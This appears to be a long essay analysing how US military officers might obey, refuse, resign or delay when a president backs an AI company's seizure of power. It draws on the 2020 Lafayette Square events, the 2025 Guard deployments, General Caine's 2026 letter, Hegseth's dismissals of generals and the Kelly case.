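Many officers would try to stay out of such a crisis. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), the political scientist Risa Brooks (not Rosa Brooks) argues that this is harder than it sounds, because officers who think professionals are apolitical by definition may stop asking whether their actions have political effects. To show how early officers learn this view, which comes from Samuel Huntington, she quotes Major General William Rapp, a former head of the Army War College, who wrote that soldiers have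 been raised on Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants.

Her main examples come from Trump's first term, when he treated the troops as political allies and urged a military audience to lobby Congress for his legislation. Generals trained to be apolitical tend to respond to such a president in one of three ways. Some keep quiet because contradicting him might influence a partisan argument. Some go along with his requests because they think deference is neutral. Others carry out his policies slowly or distort their advice. Their silence or apparent compliance can lead the public to think the military is on his side.

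If the president announced the company's new powers with several generals standing behind him, the generals might think they were merely attending an event as ordered. Legislators watching on television could conclude that the army had sided with him and that further opposition was pointless, and other officers might conclude the same. Risa Brooks was writing about campaign-style speeches, not a seizure of power, but the effect would probably be stronger if people were trying to guess what the army would do.

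None of this means officers should join the political fight. A general could decline to appear at the announcement and say publicly that the armed forces take no side between the company and its critics. That statement would have political consequences, as would appearing on stage.

### Officers as political arbiters

The main objection to military resistance is that officers who judge whether a president is legitimate will end up deciding who governs. Schake and Golby wrote that if the chairman used troops on his own authority, the military alone would have the power to resolve political disputes. The chairman doesn't command any forces, so Nagl and Yingling were also asking him to issue orders he had no authority to give.

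American officers might not be very good judges either. Risa Brooks reports that more of them have identified with a party since the 1970s, mostly the Republicans. In Heidi Urben's 2009 survey of Army officers, 55% agreed that civilians who give the military instructions are often motivated primarily by domestic partisan politics. An officer who believes that might mistake an ordinary policy he hates for a self-coup. Scholars of Latin America and Asia have also found that a military's professional pride can become its justification for intervening in politics.

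These are strong reasons to oppose generals who want to supervise presidents, but much weaker reasons to oppose an officer who refuses a specific unlawful act. A general who surrounds the White House with tanks has decided who will govern, whereas a colonel who won't arrest senators on their way to a vote leaves the president in office and claims no power for himself. The colonel needs an opinion only about the arrest, and a court can later decide whether he was right.

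Obeying can be a political choice too. If the colonel arrests the senators, he helps the president win the dispute with Congress, even if he wants to stay neutral. Both obeying and refusing affect the result, so it seems better for him to avoid committing a crime.

This defense of refusal works only if officers keep their refusals narrow. Andrew Milburn argued in a military journal in 2010 that an officer must disobey an order likely to harm the nation, the military or his subordinates unless its benefits clearly outweigh the harm. A general could use that standard to justify resisting a budget cut or an unpopular withdrawal. Risa Brooks cites a 2013 survey in which 23% of veterans who had held senior positions thought an officer should resist an order he considered "unwise", even at the risk of a court-martial. Under a narrower rule, an officer would refuse only the unlawful act and keep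 carrying out the president's lawful orders.

Even the narrow rule has uncomfortable results. If the president tells troops to stay in their barracks while the company takes over the Treasury, an officer can disobey only by sending armed men into Washington on his own initiative. That looks very much like a coup, and the distinction between refusing an act and choosing a government doesn't justify it. Under the rule, officers would have to wait for someone with lawful authority over them to act, and the company might win while they waited.

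Deciding whom to obey is easier in one respect when a president's term ends, because the Constitution ends it at noon on January 20. Officers who then obey the successor whom Congress has certified are following a rule they didn't make. If soldiers had stopped Congress from counting the electoral votes, officers would have much less guidance about whom to obey.

### Resigning in protest

An officer who wants neither to obey nor to refuse can try to leave. An essay from the Hoover Institution about the planning of the Iraq war argues that the Constitution requires military leaders to follow the president's orders but doesn't require them to remain in uniform when he wants something they know to be unwise. Golby reports that the share of veterans who thought a senior officer should resign in protest over an unwise order rose from 27% in 1999 to 59% in 2014.

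Feaver and Golby both dislike the idea of officers resigning in protest. They blame its popularity partly on a misreading of *Dereliction of Duty*, H. R. McMaster's history of the Vietnam War, which some officers take to mean that the Joint Chiefs should have resigned. A resignation can mobilize the public against a decision, so a general who threatens one can limit choices that belong to the president. Many officers seem not to notice this. In a survey at the National Defense University cited by Risa Brooks, more than a third of the officers didn't think mass resignations over policy would amount to a crisis.

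Some of Golby's opponents defend a limited right to resign on moral grounds. The retired general James Dubik thought that General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff during the Vietnam War, had the right to resign because he believed the president's policy was wasting lives, but only if he did so quietly, without the press conference he had reportedly planned. Don Snider, an emeritus professor at West Point, bases a similar right on the moral autonomy of the military profession. Golby replies that a chief of staff's resignation in wartime would never stay quiet, because staff would leak and members of Congress would ask questions. He adds that reasonable people disagree about when a war is wasting lives. He prefers the sociologist James Burk's "responsible obedience", under which officers give candid advice and then carry out lawful decisions even if nobody takes that advice.

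Golby has the better argument when the president's decision is lawful. In a self-coup, Golby's main reason for opposing resignation no longer applies, because the president has no right to make the decision that resigning would obstruct. Publicity also becomes an advantage, as the threat of it was in the 2004 surveillance dispute. A general who was told to help the company and quietly retired "for family reasons" would keep his conscience clear, but nobody would learn of the plan. If he told Congress why he was leaving, he might at least warn the next person to receive the order.

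Staying in post and refusing the order is usually even better than resigning, because the president then has to dismiss the officer, which takes time and attracts attention. Resignation makes more sense for an officer who advises or plans than for one whose troops are about to move. A commander who resigned an hour before his soldiers were due to enter the Capitol would leave them to face the order without him.

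### Slow-rolling

Nobody knows how common slow-rolling is. Brooks, Golby and Urben wrote in 2021 that generals often slow the implementation of civilian decisions. A reply, *The Process Is Working* (2021), called their allegations unsubstantiated. The dispute is hard to settle because a successful slow-roll looks like ordinary bureaucratic delay.

Delay can be valuable when an order's legality is uncertain, because a week might be enough for a judge to rule or for Congress to meet. But an officer who stalls secretly is setting the country's policy on his own, and neither voters nor courts can review a decision they don't know about.

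The attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, shows how delay can also hurt the institution officials want to protect. According to Crosbie, the National Guard arrived three hours after the first calls for immediate help. He relies on an analysis by Ryan Goodman and Justin Hendrix, who concluded that senior military officials had held the Guard back because they feared Trump might use the troops to keep himself in power. The Pentagon's inspector general found that defense officials hadn't delayed or obstructed the response, so the motive remains in dispute. If Goodman and Hendrix are right, the officials had a serious constitutional reason for caution, but their caution left Congress without soldiers to defend it while a mob was inside the building.

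An officer can often gain time openly, as Hoover and Gray did at the FBI when they asked for something in writing. He can tell his superior that he won't open the database until he sees the legal basis for the order. This exposes him to punishment in a way that pretending the server is broken does not, but it also gives the president a chance to show that the order is lawful.

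## What did American commanders do when a president wanted troops in the streets?

Donald Trump has wanted soldiers in American streets in both of his terms as president. In June 2020 his defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued against sending active-duty troops to face protesters, and he never gave the order. In 2025 he ordered troops into several cities, and their commanders complied. These cases show what particular officers did under pressure from an elected leader, not just what scholars think they should do. They are imperfect evidence about an AI company's seizure of power because neither was part of a plan to take away Congress's powers.

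### June 1, 2020

Protests spread across the country after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on May 25. Some protests in Washington turned violent over the following weekend, and on Sunday night someone set a fire in the basement of St. John's Church, across Lafayette Square from the White House.

On Monday morning, June 1, Trump met Defense Secretary Mark Esper, General Mark Milley and Attorney General William Barr. According to Esper's memoir, *A Sacred Oath* (2022), Trump wanted 10,000 active-duty troops in Washington and asked whether they couldn't just shoot protesters in the legs. Esper writes that all three men opposed invoking the Insurrection Act. Trump has denied the remark about shooting, and Barr told CBS that week that reports of a demand for 10,000 troops were completely false. The details depend heavily on the account of Esper, whom Trump later fired. But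 Trump publicly threatened that evening to send in the military, so he was clearly considering it.

Trump also wanted Milley to run the operation. Milley replied that he was an adviser and commanded nobody, but on a call that day Trump told governors that he had put Milley in charge. On the same call, Esper urged the governors to "dominate the battlespace", a phrase he later regretted.

Esper looked for a way to satisfy Trump without using active-duty troops against the crowds. He asked governors for National Guard troops, and eleven states sent them, bringing the Guard force in Washington to about 5,000 within days. He also moved about 1,600 active-duty soldiers, including infantry from the 82nd Airborne Division, to bases just outside the city. Those soldiers never went into the city to face protesters.

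In his memoir, Esper says these moves were meant to prevent a worse order. They may well have worked, but they also put paratroopers within a short drive of the White House in case Trump changed his mind. An officer trying to restrain a president allied with an AI company might offer a similar compromise, such as sending Guard troops to the data center instead of infantry. But if the company only needed its building guarded, the compromise would give it what it wanted.

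### Lafayette Square

At about 6:30 that evening, police drove a largely peaceful crowd away from Lafayette Square with shields, horses and chemical irritants. Trump spoke in the Rose Garden a few minutes later and promised to deploy the military wherever a city or state failed to stop the unrest. He then walked across the square to be photographed outside the church. Esper and Milley walked with him, Milley in combat fatigues.

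The Interior Department's inspector general concluded in June 2021 that the Park Police had cleared the area so a contractor could put up a fence, and had started planning this before they knew Trump might come out. But he didn't seek interviews with Barr, who had visited the square shortly before the police moved, or White House staff. His findings are good evidence of why the Park Police acted, but much weaker evidence of what the White House wanted.

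Major Adam DeMarco of the D.C. National Guard, who was in the square as a liaison officer, told a House committee in July 2020 that the protesters had been peaceful and that the police had used excessive force. By his account, the Guard troops stood behind the police and didn't push the crowd back. But later that night, Guard helicopters hovered so low over protesters elsewhere in the city that the wind from the rotors drove people away. Trump didn't need to invoke the Insurrection Act, because the president already commands the District's Guard.

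Esper and Milley spent the morning arguing against using active-duty troops, but by evening they appeared to be endorsing a crackdown. They had accompanied the president at his request, and nobody had given them an unlawful order.

### From Milley's message to his apology

On June 2, Milley sent a one-page message to the commanders of the armed forces. He reminded them that every service member swears an oath to the Constitution, which protects free speech and peaceful assembly. He added by hand that they would stay true to that oath and to the American people. He didn't mention Trump or tell anyone to disobey an order.

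On June 3, Esper went further and told reporters at the Pentagon, "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act", adding that active-duty troops should enforce the law only as a last resort. Trump was furious, according to Esper. After a visit to the White House that day, Esper reversed a decision to start sending some of the active-duty soldiers home, but within days they were leaving anyway. Trump kept him in office until the week after the November election.

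Milley apologized on June 11 in a recorded speech to graduates of the National Defense University. "I should not have been there," he said of the walk across the square, and he explained that his presence had made the military look involved in domestic politics. He had also drafted a resignation letter accusing Trump of doing great harm to the country, but he never sent it because he decided he could do more good by staying. Susan Glasser and Peter Baker published the letter in The New Yorker in 2022.

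Esper's statement on June 3 was probably the boldest thing either man did. He spoke publicly and from within the chain of command, so Trump could have invoked the Act only against the stated advice of his own defense secretary. The statement was also lawful, since a secretary may tell the public what he has recommended, though the president may fire him for it.

It's hard to know how much the statement mattered. Barr had also opposed the Act, the Guard had arrived in large numbers, and the protests in Washington were becoming calmer. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, publicly condemned his conduct the same day. Any of these could have been decisive. Trump could have signed a proclamation on June 1 over everyone's objections but didn't, so he may never have been as determined as he sounded.

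Trump didn't sign an order invoking the Insurrection Act, so no commander had to decide whether to obey one. June 2020 tested whether advisers could talk a president out of using active-duty troops, but not whether those troops would have refused to go. The soldiers waiting outside Washington had followed every order they received. If Trump had invoked the Act and sent them in, the order would have looked lawful, and most of them would probably have gone.

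### The weeks before Biden's inauguration

After Trump lost the 2020 election, some of his supporters wanted him to use the military to challenge the result. Michael Flynn, a retired general who had briefly been his national security adviser, said on television in December that Trump could send troops to states he had lost and have them rerun the election. A draft executive order would have told the defense secretary to seize voting machines. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy and General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, responded to the talk of troops by saying that the military had no role in determining the outcome of an American election.

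Trump discussed these ideas with Flynn and others at a long and angry White House meeting on December 18. The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, and other lawyers fought the plan to seize the machines. Trump never signed the order, so the Pentagon never had to decide whether to obey it. NOTUS's *Top General Says Military Has ‘No Plans’ to Deploy to Polls* (2026) reports that Trump said in January 2026 that he regretted not sending the National Guard to seize election equipment. This suggests that a president who is talked out of such an order in one crisis may still give it in the next.

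On January 3, 2021, The Washington Post published a letter from all ten living former defense secretaries, including Esper and the Republicans Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld. They wrote that using the armed forces to resolve election disputes would be dangerous, unlawful and unconstitutional, and that officials who ordered it or carried it out could face criminal penalties. They also called on acting defense secretary Christopher Miller to help with the transfer of power.

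The ten former secretaries, who came from both parties, had no authority over any soldier. But after their letter, an officer who thought such an order illegal knew he was not alone. He also had reason to think he might be prosecuted if he obeyed and Trump left office. A president working with an AI company would presumably try to prevent such a letter by keeping the plan secret or moving too fast for anyone to organize one.

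Three days later, a mob attacked the Capitol. On January 12, Milley and the other seven members of the Joint Chiefs signed a memo to the whole force. They called the attack a direct assault on Congress and the constitutional process, warned that disrupting that process was against the law, and said that Joe Biden would become commander in chief on January 20.

Trump was still president and still claimed that he had won, so the chiefs were contradicting him about who had won the election. They were not disobeying him, because he had given no order on the subject. Congress had also counted the electoral votes by then, so the chiefs could report a result that it had already settled. The memorandum doesn't show what they would have written if the mob had destroyed the ballots or kept Congress from meeting until January 20.

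In a takeover by an AI company, the chiefs might have no certified successor to name. If the president had three years left in office and had merely given the company some of Congress's powers, the chiefs couldn't tell the troops that he would stop being their commander on a particular date.

### Milley's calls to China

Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on October 30, 2020, and again on January 8, 2021. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* (2021), which revealed the calls, Milley assured Li that the United States wasn't about to attack and promised to warn him if it was.

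Critics said that a general had gone behind the president's back and offered to betray American plans to an adversary. If Trump had been planning an attack, warning Li could have got American troops killed and would have been unjustifiable under any theory of civilian control.

Milley defended his calls to Li before the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 2021. He said intelligence had shown that the Chinese feared an attack. He was certain Trump intended none, he said, and his task was to calm them. He also said Esper had directed the first call, Miller's office had coordinated the second, and other officials had listened to both. He told Congress he had said something like "I'll probably call you" while explaining to Li that any war would follow a visible rise in tension. But Miller said he had not authorized the second call.

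If Milley's account is accurate, the October call was ordinary military diplomacy, though one sentence in it was unwise. The January call is harder to defend because Miller disputed that it was authorized. But neither call was a refusal to obey, since Trump hadn't ordered an attack.

Milley's meeting on January 8 with the officers who would handle a nuclear launch order is more relevant to a self-coup. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called him, worried about Trump's control of nuclear weapons, he gathered them to review the procedure and remind them that he was part of it. The chairman is supposed to be consulted, so a reminder was proper. If he meant that they shouldn't carry out a valid order without his approval, he was claiming a veto that no law gives him. Woodward and Costa's account comes close to that reading, but Milley told the Senate that he had only reviewed the process.

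Trump's second administration treats Milley as an example of what officers should not do. On November 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an audience at the Naval War College that people who knew Milley should still "study his failures", according to Fakti.bg's *The US is carrying out the “most sweeping change”*, which relays reporting by Stars and Stripes. He said military schools had avoided studying Milley's actions, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the COVID-19 vaccine mandate, and he announced 33 directives for reforming those schools. Bloomberg's *Hegseth Orders Senior Military Schools to Focus on ‘Victory’* reports that an 18-month review by Hegseth's office had found "a stubborn undercurrent of passive-aggressive institutional resistance" to the administration's changes.

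Hegseth has a point that officers should study Milley's conduct, because reasonable people disagree about it. But he runs the schools, and the same speech covered how they would hire and assess teachers. If instructors present everything Milley did as insubordination, a future chairman may hesitate even to send a message about the oath.

### The deployments of 2025

In his second term, Trump gave the orders he had only threatened to give in 2020. He did so without the Insurrection Act, mostly by federalizing National Guard troops under a different statute.

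| City | What Trump ordered | What the troops did | Who challenged it, and the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, June 2025 | About 4,000 Guard troops and 700 Marines | Guarded federal buildings and accompanied immigration agents | California sued. Judges ruled against the deployment, but the final appeal ruling came months after the troops had left |
| Washington, August 2025 | The District's own Guard, joined by troops from several Republican-led states | Patrolled streets, stations and monuments | The District sued. A judge found the deployment probably illegal, but an appeals court let it continue |
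| Portland, September 2025 | 200 Oregon Guard troops, then some from California | Mostly waited at bases | Oregon and the city sued, and a judge whom Trump had appointed blocked the deployment |
| Chicago, October 2025 | About 300 Illinois Guard troops and 200 from Texas | Spent about a day at an immigration facility, then mostly waited | Illinois and the city sued, and the Supreme Court kept the deployment blocked |

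In all four cities, the commanders obeyed the president until a court stopped them, and then obeyed the court. No general is publicly known to have refused any of these orders. Trump sent 7,000 troops into cities over governors' objections in 2025, according to a letter from Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

That doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the commanders. The orders came through the chain of command and cited a statute, and judges disagreed about whether they were lawful. A colonel who refused to go to Los Angeles in June 2025 would have seen the Ninth Circuit temporarily side with the president within two weeks. The same judges changed their minds in October 2026, but he could hardly have based his defense at a court-martial on predicting that.

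Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops in Los Angeles, testified in court that August that his troops had learned that the Posse Comitatus Act prohibited police work such as crowd and traffic control. But he also received legal advice that a "constitutional exception" allowed some of this work when the troops were protecting federal agents or property. Judge Charles Breyer ruled in September that no such exception existed and that the deployment had violated the Act.

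Sherman had also objected to an early plan for a show of force by immigration agents and soldiers in MacArthur Park, because he expected the park to be crowded that day. He testified that a Border Patrol commander responded by questioning his loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead on a quieter day in July, after Hegseth approved it.

Sherman advised against the order and got it changed to a safer version, but the operation still went ahead. This is how a conscientious general behaves when he thinks an order is lawful but unwise. If the plan had been part of a power grab, his objection would only have delayed it by a few weeks.

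The most effective refusals came from people outside the chain of command. Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, declined to send his state's National Guard to Washington. He could refuse because the administration had asked for the troops and hadn't federalized them. Governors and mayors who couldn't refuse went to court, where they didn't risk prison if they were wrong about the law.

But lawsuits helped much less in Washington, where the president needs no governor's consent to use the local Guard. Raw Story's *National Guard general sends Trump a message on possible orders* reports that nearly 2,500 Guard members were still there when General Steven Nordhaus, chief of the National Guard Bureau, testified to a House subcommittee ahead of the midterms. A deployment that began as a response to a crime emergency had become routine. Soldiers who have patrolled a city for a year may not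 notice when their presence starts serving another purpose, such as protecting a company from Congress.

### Minneapolis in January 2026

Trump came close to invoking the Insurrection Act in January 2026. After an immigration agent killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, protesters confronted federal agents there for weeks, and on January 15 Trump threatened to use the Act. The Pentagon told about 1,500 soldiers of the 11th Airborne Division in Alaska to prepare to deploy. Trump then said he saw no reason to use the Act for the moment, and the soldiers never went to Minneapolis.

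The White House aides who opposed Vice President Vance's push for the Act seem to have won the argument. But the New York Times story about the dispute relies on people who described private conversations and may want credit for restraining Trump, and it doesn't prove that the aides' arguments changed his mind.

In 2020 Esper, then defense secretary, opposed invoking the Act and said publicly that the situation didn't justify it. If the reporting is right, the argument had changed by 2026. The known objections came from political aides, who made them in private and asked mainly whether the Act would be useful. Their answer depended on the fact that Trump already had thousands of immigration agents in Minnesota who followed his orders. An aide who asked the same question about sending troops to an AI company's data center might conclude that they would be very useful.

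The soldiers in Alaska, like those outside Washington in 2020, prepared as instructed. Preparing to deploy is lawful, and refusing would have made little sense. But in both cases the military had done everything short of entering the city before the president decided whether to send troops in.

### General Caine's letter

By the summer of 2026, Democrats feared that Trump would use troops in the midterm elections on November 3. On August 18 Slotkin wrote to Caine, asking him to confirm that the military would not send active-duty or federalized Guard troops to polling places or use them to seize ballots or voting machines. She also asked whether he would refuse an order from Trump to do either for political purposes, and whether he would refuse an order to prevent lawfully elected members of Congress or state officials from taking office.

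Slotkin pointed out that the ban on troops at polling places dates from 1865 and that no president has ever invoked its exception for repelling armed enemies, even during the Second World War. A separate law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for service members to interfere with election officials or seize election materials. She added that the head of Northern Command, who would probably receive an order to send troops to the polls, had testified that doing so for political purposes would be illegal. These rules are much clearer than those Sherman had to apply in Los Angeles.

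Caine's reply became public at the end of August. He wrote that the armed forces had "no plans" to send federal troops or federalized Guard members to polling places or to use them to seize election materials. He added that nobody had given him an unlawful order about the midterms and that he didn't expect one. NOTUS, which quotes the letter, notes that having no plans is different from promising never to send troops.

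Caine does not say whether he would refuse an order in any of the passages that NOTUS quotes. He wrote that the military "will continue to act, in accordance with the Constitution and the law". Esper used the same words in 2020, when Slotkin, then a member of the House, and her colleague Mikie Sherrill asked him similar questions. He answered three of the questions with only that sentence, including one about whether he would refuse to send troops to the polls.

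Milley had been more direct in 2020, telling the two congresswomen that he saw no role for the military in elections and that he would follow lawful orders but not an unlawful one, according to Talking Points Memo's *Top General Promises An 'Apolitical' Military*. When Slotkin asked Hegseth at a hearing in April 2026 whether he would follow orders to seize ballots, he called the question a "gotcha hypothetical". He said he had never been ordered to do anything illegal, adding "and I won't", as CBS News' *Slotkin presses Hegseth, Caine to keep U.S. military out of the midterm* reports. Hegseth had not answered Slotkin's letter when Caine's reply came out.

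A chairman has decent reasons to avoid saying which orders he would refuse. A general who says in advance that he would disobey the president sounds as if he supervises the president, and Caine might have lost his job before the election for saying so. He had apparently thought about the problem, since the Daily Beast's *Trump’s Handpicked Top General Took Legal Advice on Illegal Orders* says that after the Democratic lawmakers' video of November 2025, he reportedly sought legal advice on what a commander should do with an unlawful order.

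Even a blunter promise would have meant less than it seems, because the president's lawyers could have declared the order lawful, and Caine wouldn't have carried it out himself. His letter was still useful, because he had publicly stated that no deployment was planned. If troops had then appeared at the polls, everyone would have known that something had changed since August, and Congress could have asked him to explain the change.

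### Election day and after

No federal troops are reported to have gone to polling places on November 3. Immigration agents also stayed away from the polls, and the FBI seized no ballots at processing centers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of election day interference fizzle, but federal war on voter fraud* (2026), which looked mainly at California. The Justice Department sent about a thousand election monitors, who caused little trouble.

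Some National Guard troops worked on the election under their governors' command. UA.News' *National Guard to assist with US midterm elections in seven states*, citing The Hill, describes plans for about 100 Guard members in civilian clothes to help watch ballot drop boxes in seven counties of Washington state, where an arsonist had damaged hundreds of ballots in 2024. Myportal.gr's *Εκλογές στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), citing CNN, reports that they were to be unarmed. Guard specialists helped protect election computer networks in Iowa, Colorado and North Carolina, a common arrangement that at least 14 states used in 2022.

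Shortly before the vote, the journalist Ken Klippenstein wrote, citing unnamed military sources, that Guard units were being quietly activated for a mission covering all 50 states despite the Pentagon's assurances, according to Raw Story's *National Guard undermining Pentagon promises against election interference* (2026). Units could have been on standby everywhere without breaking Caine's assurance, which concerned federal troops at polling places and the seizure of election materials. Nothing that happened on election day suggests they were there to interfere.

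Trump is not known to have ordered any troops to the polls, so once again no commander had to decide whether to refuse. The military therefore does not deserve credit for the calm. Huseman's *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized* (2026) raises three other explanations: the courts, the preparations of election officials, and a Republican defeat too large to challenge. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trump accepted the results (The Standard, *US pro-Trump election deniers crash against 'blue tsunami'*, 2026).

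Slotkin's last question remains open because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. An order to keep elected members from taking their seats would be much closer to a self-coup than an order to patrol a city. The published passages of Caine's letter don't mention such an order.

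## Can a leader remove those who would refuse?

A president who expects a general to refuse an order can give the job to someone else. Richard Nixon did this on October 20, 1973, when he told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired Cox that night. The two refusals didn't save Cox's job, though public anger forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

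Some simple arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose only one general in five would help an AI company take over a federal department. If the generals decide independently, the chance that at least one of n generals agrees is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

If each general independently had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance of finding at least one willing general would be 20% after asking one, 67% after five and 89% after ten. A president could probably find a willing general even if most would refuse. In reality, the decisions wouldn't be independent, because several public refusals might encourage the next general to refuse too, or several dismissals might frighten him into agreeing. Each dismissal also takes time and attracts attention. The president can avoid most of that delay and attention by replacing officers who might refuse months earlier, citing reasons unrelated to the company.

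### Who can remove whom

The president can remove the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the service chiefs, the combatant commanders, and the directors of the CIA and the FBI at any time without giving a reason. The FBI director's ten-year term limits how long he can serve but doesn't protect him from dismissal. The defense secretary can reassign most other senior officers, including those who run the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the military.

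In peacetime the president can't dismiss an officer from the armed forces without a court-martial. But he can take away the officer's command, which is enough if he only wants the officer out of the way. Three- and four-star officers hold their rank because of their post, so one who loses that post must usually move to another at that level within 60 days, retire or accept a lower rank. The president can also stop a colonel from becoming a general by removing the colonel's name from the list that a promotion board sends him.

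Congress has much less power over dismissals than over appointments. The Senate must confirm generals and admirals, and a single senator can delay their confirmation for months. In 2023, Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 promotions over the Pentagon's abortion policy. The Democrats who take over the Senate in January 2027 could reject Trump's nominees. But when a service chief leaves, the deputy normally does the job until the Senate confirms a successor, and the president can remove the deputy too.

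In 1867 Congress barred President Andrew Johnson from removing Ulysses Grant as head of the army without the Senate's approval, because it feared Johnson would use the army to obstruct Reconstruction in the South. Johnson considered the law unconstitutional, and Congress repealed it after he left office. A similar law today would face the same objection, and the president could veto it.

### Dismissals since January 2025

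Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have used these powers far more than their recent predecessors. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* lists the removals most important to this question.

| Date | Officer | Known circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Hegseth said the president should be able to pick his own adviser |
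| February 2025 | Admiral Lisa Franchetti, head of the Navy, and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer | Hegseth thanked them but gave no reason |
| February 2025 | Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force | Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who weren't "roadblocks" |
| April 2025 | General Timothy Haugh, head of the NSA and Cyber Command | The Pentagon gave no reason. Laura Loomer, an activist who campaigns against officials she considers disloyal to Trump, played a part, according to CBS's sources |
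| August 2025 | Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the DIA | News outlets had reported his agency's view that American strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months |
| April 2026 | General Randy George, Army chief of staff | Hegseth asked him to retire immediately, during the war with Iran |

Hegseth also forced out General Christopher Donahue, who led the Army in Europe and Africa. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll later resigned. A source told CBS that Driscoll had complained about Hegseth pushing out many of the generals who were modernizing the Army.

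On September 30, 2026, Hegseth told troops at Quantico, Virginia, that according to "number-crunchers" he had fired 10% of generals and admirals, and that he had cut the number of posts by another 10%. The first figure would mean more than 80 officers, since Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026) puts the total in May 2025 at 831. But the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) counts just over two dozen military leaders whom Trump and Hegseth had fired or pushed to retire, about 3% of that total.

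The claim that Hegseth fired a tenth of the generals and admirals rests on his word. The Pentagon's figures show 851 of them in July 2026, 20 more than in May 2025, but these totals don't show how many he fired, because promoting a replacement for a fired officer leaves the total unchanged. Gândul's *Șeful Pentagonului anunță tăieri masive în conducerea armatei SUA* points out that Hegseth may have been counting posts rather than people. The Pentagon declined to clarify his remarks to Vanguard. The true number could well be higher than two dozen, since some less prominent officers may have left without publicity.

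Hegseth calls the dismissals "accountability". He has long argued that the Pentagon has too many senior officers and many of them cared more about diversity programs than about fighting. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told the Los Angeles Times that there might be "some validity" to thinning out a top-heavy force, but he wanted to see Hegseth's reasoning. Every president is entitled to commanders he trusts, and a new president may reasonably want different ones.

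Critics think Trump is selecting officers for loyalty. Rosa Brooks writes that he replaced the first officers he fired with people he considered more loyal to his agenda, and that the remaining officers learned that displeasing him ends careers. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that Hegseth had ended the careers of dozens of accomplished officers and refused to explain why.

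None of the officers in the table is publicly known to have been removed for refusing to carry out an operation, so the removals are weak evidence that Trump was preparing to give unlawful orders. Kruse's case is still worrying, because his agency had produced an unwelcome estimate. An intelligence chief who remembered his case might hesitate to report that the AI company the president backed had broken into a government network.

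Removing the military's top lawyers affects refusal more directly, because soldiers who doubt an order usually ask a judge advocate. Brooks and Vanguard say Hegseth fired three, while CBS says the Navy's top lawyer had already retired. Hegseth described these lawyers as a small, insulated group protecting the status quo, and in a 2024 book he accused military lawyers of tying soldiers' hands. That complaint is legitimate if lawyers were inventing restrictions that no law required. But a major in a brigade's legal office can't be sure which objections her superiors will regard as roadblocks, so she may not raise the doubtful ones.

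### The lawmakers' video and Senator Kelly

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies posted a video called "Don't Give Up the Ship". They were Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. They said threats to the Constitution were coming from within the country and told service members that they could, and must, refuse illegal orders. They gave no example of an illegal order, so the video would have been little help to a soldier who was unsure about a particular one.

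Two days later, Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" and demanded that the six be arrested and tried. The other five lawmakers described what followed in a brief supporting Kelly, *Brief for Amici Curiae Representative Maggie Goodlander* (Goodlander, Crow and colleagues, 2026). The FBI's counterterrorism division asked to interview all six, and prosecutors then contacted them but couldn't say which crime they were investigating. On February 10, 2026, the Justice Department reportedly asked a grand jury in Washington to indict them, and it refused, apparently unanimously.

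Kelly faced further action because he is a retired Navy captain. Retired officers draw military pay, remain subject to military law and can be recalled to duty. In November, the Pentagon said it might recall Kelly for a court-martial. On January 5, Hegseth formally censured him, began a review that could reduce his retired rank and pay, and warned that he might be prosecuted if he continued. Kelly sued a week later.

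Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a George W. Bush appointee, blocked the punishment on February 12. He held in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) that Kelly would probably win his claim that Hegseth had retaliated against him for speech protected by the First Amendment. The government relied on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. Leon replied that no court had extended that reasoning to retired officers, who no longer live under military discipline, and that it was even weaker for a senator whose job includes overseeing the military.

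At the appeals court hearing on May 7, Justice Department lawyer John Bailey argued that Kelly's other statements, such as his criticism of the boat strikes, showed that he meant to encourage disobedience. This argument isn't absurd, because a senator who calls an operation illegal and also tells troops to refuse illegal orders may lead some of them to refuse to take part in it. But when judges pressed Bailey, he conceded that Kelly never said "disobey lawful orders" in the video, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*.

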